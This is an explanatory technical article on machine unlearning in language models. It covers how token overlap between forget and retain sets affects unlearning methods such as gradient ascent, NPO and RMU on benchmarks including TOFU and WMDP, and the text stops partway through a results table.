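# How token overlap between forget and retain data affects machine unlearning in language models

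## What is unlearning, and what are forget and retain data?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge or text from a trained model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In a language model, the material to remove and the material to keep share words, phrases and sometimes facts, so an update aimed at one also affects the other.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and a run of n consecutive tokens is an n-gram. If each word counts as one token, the phrase "the train leaves early" has four unigrams (single tokens) and three bigrams (pairs). Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and computes again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these single predictions:

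$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the answer before token t. Training uses gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the prediction loss, −log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so every token, whether part of a surname or a comma, adds its own term to the loss.

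### Why remove something after training

Language models memorise some of their training text, including text that is private or copyrighted. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives social security numbers and passages from the Harry Potter novels as examples. It also cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people ask for their data to be deleted. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds the copyright suits against OpenAI and GitHub. A third motive for unlearning is safety. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Developers already train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users find prompts that get round the refusal, and those prompts would not work if the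 model no longer held the knowledge.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted text, but for a large model this costs too much to do on request. Requests also keep arriving. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart, each with a legal right to an answer within 30 days. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) point out that retraining may also be impossible because the original training data is unavailable or because nobody can tell which documents produced a given behaviour.

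### The two sets and the standard of success

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, which is the text it should remove from the model, and a retain set, which is text that preserves the model's other knowledge during the process. In theory, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but in practice it is a much smaller sample that represents that data.

By the standard definition, which is open to dispute, unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like one retrained without the forget data. Retraining without that data is called exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning uses less computation by adjusting the existing model, with the aim of producing similar behavior. Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and they differ in how closely their tests match the standard definition.

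For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. They trained models on all the pairs, then tried to make the models forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors while retaining the rest. They measured forget quality by statistically comparing each model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors, and model utility by combining scores on the retained authors, real authors and general world facts.

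MUSE has two forget sets. One is the Harry Potter novels, with fan-wiki pages about Harry Potter as the retain set. The other is a batch of BBC news articles, with other BBC articles as the retain set. MUSE tests whether the model still recites the text in the forget set, answers questions about it or shows signs of having been trained on it. It also tests how well the model answers questions about the retain set, and whether the results hold up for larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

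WMDP tests the unlearning of hazardous knowledge. Its forget data consists of biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and its retain data is Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues measure unlearning by accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. After successful unlearning, accuracy should fall to 25%, the level expected from guessing. They also check separately whether the model keeps its general abilities.

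*RWKU* (2024) tests whether a model can forget what it learned about 200 famous people in its original training while keeping what it knows about related people and the world at large. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the protocol, which compares results on 13,131 questions and other probes about the 200 people with results on "neighbour" probes about related subjects and on general tests.

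Only TOFU and MUSE compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. TOFU does this with a measure called forget quality. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, after correcting for length. They calculate these ratios for the unlearned model and for the retrained model, which was not trained on that author. Forget quality is the probability, from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, of a gap at least this large between the two sets of ratios if both came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, and a value above 0.05 usually counts as meaningful forgetting.

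A retrained model still scores above zero on questions about the forget set, so zero is the wrong target for unlearning. MUSE grades answers by their word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. On questions about the Harry Potter novels, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 58.3 for the original model and 28.9 for the retrained one. Part of the retrained model's score presumably comes from ordinary phrasing and sensible guesses. A method that drives the score to zero has removed more than the model learned from the forget set. Lee and colleagues also count this as a privacy failure, because an abnormally high loss on a text reveals that someone tried to erase it.

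Choosing a retain set involves deciding how much it should overlap with the forget set. Li and colleagues collected biology and computing texts as retain data for WMDP. With an early version of their method, they got better results from general Wikipedia text, because the model relearned what it was meant to forget when the retain data was too similar to the forget data. Maini and colleagues suggest instead that text close in meaning to the forget set would make a good retain set. *RepSelect* (2026) takes this second approach on RWKU, using passages about ten famous people as the forget set and passages about ten others, similar in style and topic, as the retain set.

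The usual test of general knowledge is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects. Its average can hide large drops in individual subjects. The early version of Li and colleagues' method cut the biosecurity score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget data, dropped sharply.

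### How the methods work

Most methods minimise a weighted sum of two losses, which Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write in this general form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell_f] + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell_r]$$

D<sub>f</sub> and D<sub>r</sub> are the forget and retain sets, and 𝔼 means the average over a set. The forget loss ℓ<sub>f</sub> falls as the model suppresses the forget text. The retain loss ℓ<sub>r</sub> is often the ordinary prediction loss on retain text, which falls as the model predicts that text better. The weights α<sub>f</sub> and α<sub>r</sub> set the balance between the two losses. The basic methods apply the forget loss equally to every token of a forget text and differ mainly in their choice of ℓ<sub>f</sub>.

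Gradient ascent is the simplest choice. It runs training backwards on the forget set by minimising the log-probability that training had raised:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore keeps lowering the probability of text the model has already forgotten. Zhang and colleagues call the result "catastrophic collapse". Forget quality improves briefly, then drops sharply along with the model's general usefulness, and the output turns to gibberish. When Fan and colleagues used gradient ascent to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.00. Adding a retain loss, a combination called gradient difference, brought utility back up to 0.56, but forget quality stayed below 10⁻⁸.

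Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by keeping only the rejected half and putting the forget text there:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The reference p<sub>ref</sub> is the model as it stood before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. The loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient, the direction and size of the push on the parameters, is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

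$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical and w is 1. As the forget text becomes less likely, w shrinks and the push weakens. With β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use, and a twenty-token answer, w drops to 0.18 once each token is about a third as likely as before, which makes the whole answer about ten billion times less likely. As β approaches zero, this weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

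The retain loss also helped with forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on the 10% TOFU task, both forget quality and utility rose, but forget quality fell at higher weights. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while the forget loss removes particular facts. This roughly matches a model retrained without the forget data, which answers questions about that data fluently but incorrectly.

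SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the reference model and divides by length instead. With its optional margin term at zero, as in most of their experiments, the loss is:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

Fan and colleagues criticise NPO because w starts near 1 for every text, which makes the early steps amount to gradient ascent, and because measuring progress against the old model misdirects the unlearning effort. Strongly memorised text and short answers get too little of it. On TOFU, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half. SimNPO raised overall forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, while utility barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.58. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) is less favourable to SimNPO, arguing that without a reference model, nothing in the forget loss keeps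 the model near its starting point. In the paper's tests, utility fell steeply even with a retain loss. Fan and colleagues' own figures partly support this. On the authors that the model was supposed to keep, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54 under SimNPO and to 0.47 under NPO, a drop largely hidden by the composite score.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP, works inside the model. At each layer the model turns every token into a representation, a long list of numbers that later layers use to make the prediction. RMU picks one layer and a random direction, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes its two parts as a push on forget text and a tether on retain text. In symbols:

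$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\|h_\theta - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\|h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}}\right\|^2$$

h<sub>θ</sub> is the representation in the model being changed, and h<sub>ref</sub> is the one in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a fixed random vector of length one, and c sets how far along u the representations of forget text have to move. The first term moves these representations towards a point that carries no useful information for the later layers, and the second keeps the representations of retain text where they were. RMU does not directly lower the probability of the forget text, but it has a similar effect. Huu-Tien and colleagues show that a small random shift in a representation raises the prediction loss on average if the loss curves upwards around the starting point.

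*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) describes UNDIAL as a method that trains the model to imitate adjusted output probabilities in which memorised tokens are less likely.

In their basic form, gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of the whole forget answer, and RMU moves the representations of all its tokens. Suppose a model has to forget the TOFU answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The secret is the last two words, and the model needs "writes in the genre of" for every other author.

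## How is overlap between the two sets measured, and does it predict failure?

One way to measure overlap is to count the n-grams, short word sequences such as "writes in the genre of", that occur in both the forget set and the retain set. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) used this count as "a measurement of unlearning difficulty" in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They found substantial overlap between WMDP's forget data and the retain data published with it, and their unlearning method mostly failed when they used that retain data. But this is weak evidence that shared wording caused the failure, because the experiment changed the topic of the retain text as well as its wording.

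### Counting shared n-grams

The score starts from a single retain document x with k tokens, which contains k − n + 1 n-grams. For each forget document, Dang and colleagues calculate the fraction of those n-grams that also occur in it. They then average the fractions over all the forget documents:

$$O_n(x) = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x_F \in D_f}\;\frac{1}{k-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-n+1}\mathbb{I}\left[x_{i:i+n-1} \in x_F\right]$$

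The indicator 𝕀 equals 1 if the n-gram starting at token i occurs in the forget document x<sub>F</sub>, and 0 otherwise. The score for a retain set is the average of its documents' scores.

Suppose the retain text is "the toxin treats migraine", the forget text is "the toxin blocks nerves", and each word is one token. Two of the four retain unigrams, "the" and "toxin", occur in the forget text, so the unigram score is 2/4. The retain text has three bigrams, "the toxin", "toxin treats" and "treats migraine". Only "the toxin" occurs in the forget text, so the bigram score is 1/3.

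Suppose we add a second forget document, "heavy rain floods roads". It shares no words with the retain sentence, so the averages fall to 1/4 and 1/6, even though half of the retain words still occur somewhere in the forget set. A score of 20% therefore means that a typical forget document contains about a fifth of the tokens in a typical retain document. The fraction that occurs somewhere in the whole forget set cannot be lower than the score, and is usually much higher. The score also tends to rise with the length of the forget documents, since longer documents contain more different words. It also gives "the" the same weight as "toxin", although "the" appears in almost any English text.

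Dang and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each WMDP set. The average overlap was 20.8% for unigrams and 5.5% for bigrams in biology, and 27.5% and 12.3% in cybersecurity. They call this a high degree of overlap but give no score for Wikitext, the collection of Wikipedia articles usually used as retain data for WMDP. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 20.8% is particular to biology papers and how much is ordinary English.

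Another way to measure overlap is to compare meanings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) converts questions about scientific papers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar the embeddings are. For each forget paper, it takes the highest similarity between any of its questions and any question about an unrelated retain paper. These maximums averaged about 0.53 and none reached 0.8, the threshold for significant overlap, so the paper treats the two sets as effectively disjoint. The calculation leaves out the retain paper that corresponds directly to each forget paper, where one would expect the most overlap. Two sets can also pass this test and still share a lot of vocabulary.

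### Where the overlap in WMDP comes from

Li and colleagues tried to keep the WMDP forget and retain sets separate. For biology, they took both from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The forget set contains papers the question writers had used. They sampled the retain set from papers across general biology, leaving out the forget papers and using keywords to exclude the benchmark's topics, such as reverse genetics and viral vector research.

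For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub with two lists of keywords. The forget list included "binary exploitation", "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing", and the retain list included "data structures", "databases" and "operating systems". They then used a language model, Mixtral, to rate each forget passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive hacking, and kept only passages that scored at least 9.

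Keyword filtering removes topics but leaves most of a field's common language in place. A paper on baker's yeast would pass the filter but could describe cell cultures, gene expression and statistical tests in the same words as a paper on a dangerous virus. Dang and colleagues likewise attribute the overlap to the two sets' common source.

### Similar retain text blocked forgetting

Dang and colleagues tested this retain data with Adaptive RMU, their modification of RMU. Ordinary RMU pushes the representations of forget text towards a target of fixed length c. With c at 6.5, they found that this worked when they applied it at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr but not at later layers. There the representations were already longer than the target, and the forget loss did not converge. Adaptive RMU instead sets the length of the target in proportion to the length of the original representation:

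$$\ell_f = \left\|\,h_\theta - \beta\,\|h_{\text{ref}}\|\,u\,\right\|^2$$

The reported results use β = 5, which makes the target five times as long as the original representation. The retain loss is the same as in RMU. Each run lasted 500 steps and changed the parameters of the chosen layer and the two before it.

Dang and colleagues used Wikitext as the retain set in their main experiments. They then replaced it with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity retain sets and repeated the procedure at each layer from 3 to 31. The table gives Zephyr's accuracy in percent for selected layers. The target for biology and cybersecurity is about 25, the level of guessing.

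| Retain text | Layer | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| Wikitext | 7 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |
| WMDP retain sets | 6 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| WMDP retain sets | 7 | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |
| WMDP retain sets | 8 | 49.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| WMDP retain sets | 9 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 57.6 |
| WMDP retain sets | 10 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 29.3 |

With the WMDP retain sets, biology accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 64.6% at 26 of the 29 layers. It fell substantially only at layers 6, 8 and 10, where the model also lost much of its general knowledge. Unlearning came closest to succeeding on cybersecurity at layer 7, where accuracy dropped by about ten points with almost no loss in MMLU accuracy.

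Adaptive RMU with Wikitext also worked well in models other than Zephyr. At layer 7, it cut biology accuracy from 71.2% to 29.3% in Llama-3-8B, from 67.3% to 26.3% in Mistral-7B and from 64.8% to 26.1% in Yi-6B, while MMLU fell by 2 to 3.5 points. But even with Wikitext, it had little effect in the last layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, biology accuracy stayed within about four points of the original at layers 27 to 31. In Yi-6B, however, accuracy still fell to between 39% and 46% at layers 25 to 30. The failures in Zephyr's last layers may therefore have little to do with the retain data, and a comparison of retain sets is more informative at earlier layers.

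### Distant retain text let forgetting spread

Dang and colleagues also tried to remove economics, law and physics, using textbook passages that Li and colleagues had released as forget data and Wikitext as retain data. They tested the model on the matching MMLU subjects and, separately, on the rest of MMLU. At layer 7, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 27.0% in economics, from 55.6% to 26.4% in law and from 38.5% to 23.8% in physics. But accuracy on the rest of MMLU, which the model should have kept, also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. All three subjects dropped below 30% at eight layers, including layer 7, and accuracy on the rest of MMLU was between 30.3% and 45.2% at all eight.

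Li and colleagues did less damage when they removed the same three areas in separate tests with ordinary RMU. The MMLU average fell by 1.5 points for physics, 3.6 for economics and 4.1 for law, even though that average includes the forgotten subjects. The harm was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. Removing international and professional law cut accuracy in jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%, but removing economics cut accuracy in econometrics only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Dang and colleagues give one score per layer for the rest of MMLU, so it is unclear which subject's removal caused most of the damage in their tests.

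Removing hazardous biology knowledge sharply lowered accuracy in virology but barely changed it in college biology, which fits this pattern. Li and colleagues explain that with Wikitext as the retain set, the method cannot precisely separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep.

Retain text from the same field as the forget set helps limit forgetting to the intended material, but the retain loss then preserves many of the representations that the forget loss is meant to change. Retain text from a distant field interferes less with the forget loss, but does little to protect harmless knowledge close to the forget set.

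A similar problem arises with images. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) removes one subclass of pictures from an image classifier in two stages. The first stage normally protects only images from remote classes. When it also protected images close to the forgotten ones, forgetting was less complete, and accuracy on the forget set rose to 7.13% on training images and 5.00% on test images. The effect is small, but it suggests that similar content can obstruct forgetting even without shared tokens.

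### Problems with the inference from overlap

Dang and colleagues conclude that high n-gram overlap makes the forget and retain sets less distinct and unlearning harder. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

They kept the same settings when they changed the retain data, including a retain weight of 1,200. A weight that suits Wikitext may be far too high for biology papers, where the retain loss opposes the forget loss much more directly. The best weight can vary widely. For the early version of RMU, Li and colleagues searched weights from 1 to 10,000 and chose 5,000 for Zephyr but 7 for the larger Yi-34B. The results at neighbouring layers also suggest that the two losses were poorly balanced. At layers 7 and 9 the model kept its general knowledge and nearly all its hazardous biology knowledge, while at layers 6 and 10 it lost both. The overlap between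 the data sets was the same in every run, so it cannot explain these differences. A different weight might have produced selective forgetting at some of these layers.

Switching from Wikitext to the WMDP retain sets also changed more than vocabulary, because PubMed papers differ from Wikipedia articles in subject, style and format. To isolate the effect of shared n-grams, an experiment would have to keep the subject fixed, rewrite the retain text to share more or fewer words with the forget text, and retune the method for each version.

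The two overlap scores that Dang and colleagues report do not fit the expectation that more overlap makes forgetting harder. Cybersecurity had more overlap than biology, particularly in bigrams, but at layer 7 its accuracy fell more than halfway from its original level to chance, while biology accuracy hardly changed. Two domains are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and they differ in other ways, including the model's accuracy before unlearning.

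### Later experiments

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of similar retain data with other methods. They built SUITE, a data set for removing four real topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and trained a small Llama model on the full Challenger data and on a reduced version. In the reduced version, the forget questions ask directly about the disaster, and the retain questions cover related topics. The full version adds retain questions closer to the forget set, including ones about the shuttle itself and ones that reuse the forget set's words in another context, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep. It also adds general-knowledge retain questions and reversed forget questions, which state a fact and ask which event it belongs to.

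Including the closer retain questions did not prevent forgetting. Before unlearning, the model revealed 92% of the facts when asked directly. After training on the full data, it revealed 4% with gradient difference (0% on the reduced data), 8% with NPO (16%) and 8% with RMU (4%). Accuracy on retain questions was higher with the full data than with the reduced data for gradient difference (45.2% against 23.8%) and RMU (49.8% against 46.9%), but slightly lower for NPO (39.8% against 40.8%). The original model scored 51.1%.

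A stricter test counted a fact as forgotten only if no form of question revealed it. On this test, the full data reduced the share of facts still known from 96% to 12% with NPO, but the share stayed at 100% with RMU. The reversed questions in the forget set, rather than the retain data, probably account for part of NPO's improvement. Still, the results are evidence against a general rule that similar retain data prevents unlearning. They also raise the possibility that the failure Dang and colleagues reported reflects a weakness of RMU and its variants, which both studies found hard to use with such data. The two studies' results may also differ because Peleg and colleagues tuned the methods on the Challenger topic.

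*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) compares two versions of TOFU, one with paraphrases of the forget data in the retain data. Unlearning was harder with the paraphrases. But a model retrained on that retain set would still learn the facts, so by the standard definition the unlearned model should know them too. In *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark whose documents deliberately share some facts, a method should instead preserve facts that also appear in a retained document and remove only those unique to the forgotten document. Even without paraphrases, most methods in *How Hard Can It Be?* performed poorly, and only gradient difference and the paper's own method improved both forget quality and retained performance.

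*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) reports successful unlearning with what it calls extremely overlapping sets, created by splitting TOFU's retain data into 10% to forget and 90% to keep. This shows that a method can work when both sets contain the same kind of data, but it doesn't show how difficulty changes as overlap increases, because the test covered only one level of overlap.

### Other predictors, and the choice of retain data

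Some researchers look for signs of difficulty inside the model. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) calculates a difficulty score from the model's circuits, the internal pathways that produce its answers, and uses it to select easy and hard forget sets from TOFU. With the same unlearning settings, the hard sets led to less forgetting and worse scores on retained and general knowledge than the easy sets.

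*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) predicts what a model will still reveal after unlearning from how closely a fact is connected to the rest of its knowledge. Its best predictor reached an AUC of 0.834 on new cases, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But correlations that held under a method first developed to remove Harry Potter reversed under gradient ascent with a retain loss. An n-gram score is the same whatever the unlearning method, so it is unlikely to predict failure reliably across methods.

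Many researchers now combine similar and distant retain data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports difficulty with both the WMDP sets and Wikitext, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. After trials of several combinations, it turns the WMDP texts into questions and answers and uses a retain set that is half harmless questions from the same field and half Wikitext. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also combines harmless academic texts with Wikitext. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that the retain examples closest to the forget set inside the model are harmed most, and trains on those examples more often. Some papers, such as *RA²* (2026), still use Wikitext alone. *RA²* tests knowledge close to the forget set separately so that a good MMLU average cannot hide its loss.

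## Why does forgetting one text damage others that share its words?

A language model uses the same parameters for every text. The parameters that predict "of" after "in the genre" in an answer about a forgotten author also predict it in answers about every other author. If gradient ascent changes them to make the forgotten answer less likely, the other answers usually become less likely too. A short calculation approximates the damage from one update and each token's share of it.

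### The damage from a single step

Let g<sub>f</sub> be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget text, and g<sub>r</sub> the gradient of the retain loss, which here is the ordinary prediction loss on retain text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget text by moving the parameters a small distance along g<sub>f</sub>, with step size η:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_f$$

Over a short enough distance, the retain loss changes almost in a straight line, so its change is roughly its slope times the distance moved:

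$$L_r(\theta') - L_r(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle g_f, g_r\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, the step that raises the loss on the forget text also raises the retain loss. If it is near zero, the step barely changes the retain loss, and if it is negative, the retain loss falls.

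The loss on a forget text with T tokens, averaged over its length, is the average of the losses on the single tokens. Its gradient is therefore the average of the token gradients g<sub>t</sub>, and the damage splits up in the same way:

$$L_r(\theta') - L_r(\theta) \approx \frac{\eta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g_t, g_r\rangle$$

Suppose a forget answer has ten tokens. Three are forget-specific, such as the parts of a name, and each one's gradient has an inner product of 0.1 with the retain gradient. The other seven are structural, such as "in" and "of", and each one's gradient has an inner product of 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the retain loss rises by 0.1 × (3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.059, and the structural tokens account for 95% of the rise. If the forget loss applies only to the three forget-specific tokens, the retain loss rises by 0.1 × (3 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.003. Part of this improvement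 comes from a smaller update, because the sum is still divided by ten. Dividing by three instead gives a rise of 0.010, about a sixth of the original.

The same inner product appears in several papers. *How Hard Can It Be?* finds that a training step on retain text lowers the loss on forget text when the two gradients point the same way, which undoes some of the forgetting. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) calls the product the "G-effect" and computes it at every step for a range of unlearning methods. The G-effect's sign is reversed because it uses the gradient of a loss that the method minimises, so a negative value on retain data means damage.

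### When shared words matter

The model's last layer shows where large inner products come from. This layer turns the representation h of the preceding text into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Let p be the list of these probabilities, and let e be a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. For one prediction in the forget text and one in the retain text, the last layer's part of the inner product is:

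$$\langle p_f - e_f,\; p_r - e_r\rangle \cdot \langle h_f, h_r\rangle$$

The left factor compares the model's errors on the two predictions, and the right factor compares the contexts. Suppose the contexts are similar enough that the right factor is 1, and in both texts the model assigns probability 0.6 to "of" and 0.4 to "and". If "of" is correct in both texts, the product is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32, and suppressing "of" in the forget text damages the retain text. If "of" is correct in the forget text but "and" is correct in the retain text, the product is −0.48, and suppressing "of" helps the retain text.

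A shared word therefore does the most harm when it appears in similar contexts, and counting single tokens does not measure that similarity. The harm also depends on the model's confidence. If "of" is correct in both texts and the model already gives it a probability of 0.99, the product is only 0.0002. A model may predict many structural tokens this well before unlearning, so their share of the damage can start small and grow as gradient ascent lowers their probability. Earlier layers add further terms, which depend on entanglement, the use of the same internal features for forget and retain knowledge.

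### What the approximation leaves out

The straight-line estimate ignores curvature. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives a limit on the step size below which the estimate at least gets the sign right, for updates along single directions in a weight matrix. The same argument for the whole gradient gives:

$$\eta < \frac{2\,|\langle g_f, g_r\rangle|}{\beta_r\,\|g_f\|^2}$$

where β<sub>r</sub> is an upper bound on the curvature of the retain loss. The limit shrinks with the inner product. Predictions of almost no damage, such as the 0.003 in the example, are therefore the ones that curvature can most easily overturn.

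Curvature matters most in a well-trained model. If training has brought the retain loss to a minimum, g<sub>r</sub> is zero and the formula predicts no damage, however many words the texts share. But the first ascent step moves the model away from that minimum. If the retain loss curves upwards in the direction of the update, it now has a slope, and another step in the same direction raises it further. An inner product measured only before unlearning may not capture any of this damage, so it needs to be recomputed as the model changes.

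After the first step, the token shares also stop being independent, because each prediction depends on the tokens before it and uses parameters that the other tokens' gradients have just changed. Suppressing a name can therefore alter the prediction of the words around it, even if the forget loss does not apply to them. Many training runs also use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each parameter, so the update does not point exactly along g<sub>f</sub>. The retain loss is an average, so it may show no change even when the model gets worse on some texts and better on others.

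### Why a retain loss can cancel the forgetting

If a method adds a retain loss with weight λ, the step becomes θ′ = θ + η(g<sub>f</sub> − λg<sub>r</sub>), and to first order the retain loss changes by η(⟨g<sub>f</sub>, g<sub>r</sub>⟩ − λ‖g<sub>r</sub>‖²). If the inner product is positive, the retain loss stays level when λ = ⟨g<sub>f</sub>, g<sub>r</sub>⟩ / ‖g<sub>r</sub>‖². With this weight, the loss on the forget text rises by:

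$$\eta\,\|g_f\|^2\,(1 - \cos^2\varphi)$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Gradient ascent alone would raise it by η‖g<sub>f</sub>‖². At a cosine of 0.3, 91% of the forgetting therefore survives, but at 0.9 only 19% does. A larger step could make up for the loss, though it would also make the approximation less accurate. *How Hard Can It Be?* likewise shows that the inner product determines the minimum cost, in retained performance, of a given amount of forgetting. This is the idea behind retain conflict, the unavoidable cost of suppressing a forget token while keeping performance on retain data.

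The calculation may explain the failures that Dang and colleagues saw when the retain text came from the same field as the forget text, although their method acts on representations rather than on the prediction loss. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure with gradient ascent. The aim was to make a maths model worse at counting and probability, geometry and number theory while keeping its other skills. Gradient ascent on all parameters sharply reduced accuracy on the forget problems, but it also lowered scores by more than ten points on other categories of the same test and by more than six on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With a retain loss strong enough to protect those skills, the model still solved 44 of the 150 forget problems, down from 45. Different kinds of maths problem share methods of reasoning as well as words,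 so the result does not show which caused the conflict.

### Text the model never memorised

A forget request can include facts that the model never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Confess What You Know* that including such facts adds to the damage, even though there is nothing to remove.

Kim and colleagues took 20 of the invented authors in TOFU and split 15 question-answer pairs about each into three groups of five. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on two of the groups and on all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors, which served as the retain set. They held back the third group. They then ran gradient ascent for 60 steps, once on one memorised group alone and once on that group together with the unseen one. Neither run's forget request included the other memorised group. The table gives the probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

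| Facts tested | Before unlearning | Request with memorised facts only | Request with unseen facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Memorised but not requested, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retain set, other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unseen facts barely increased the forgetting of the requested ones but greatly increased the damage to the retain set. The difference was already clear at step 36, when the two runs had forgotten the requested facts to a similar degree (0.442 and 0.410). Retain probability was 0.749 with memorised facts only and 0.485 with unseen facts added. The generated answers differed less. After 60 steps, their word overlap with the correct retain answers had fallen from 0.991 to 0.640 in one run and 0.609 in the other.

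The facts left out of the forget request were about the same authors as the facts in it, so their questions and answers shared those authors' names. Gradient ascent damaged facts about all the invented authors, but it damaged the left-out facts only slightly more than facts about other authors. Sharing a name with the forget text therefore added little damage in this experiment.

To explain the effect of the unseen facts, Kim and colleagues split the first-order damage into contributions from memorised and unseen facts, and recomputed both at every step. The inner product with the retain gradient was much larger for the unseen facts throughout. They think the gradient of a memorised fact acts on the model's knowledge of one author. The model has no such knowledge for an unseen fact, so in their view the gradient acts on abilities it uses for other texts too.

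Gradient size may also play a part. Before unlearning, the model predicted the memorised answers almost perfectly, so their gradients were small, but it presumably predicted the unseen answers less well. The inner product of two gradients grows with their lengths as well as their alignment, whereas their cosine depends only on alignment. Kim and colleagues report cosines for a further test on TOFU, which compared three ways of writing a forget set without access to the training data. The first prompts a language model to recall facts freely, the second follows the RWKU benchmark and prompts the model for text about the person, and their own method keeps only facts that the model repeats consistently.

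| Forget set | Requested facts outside the training data | Cosine between their gradient and the retain gradient | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
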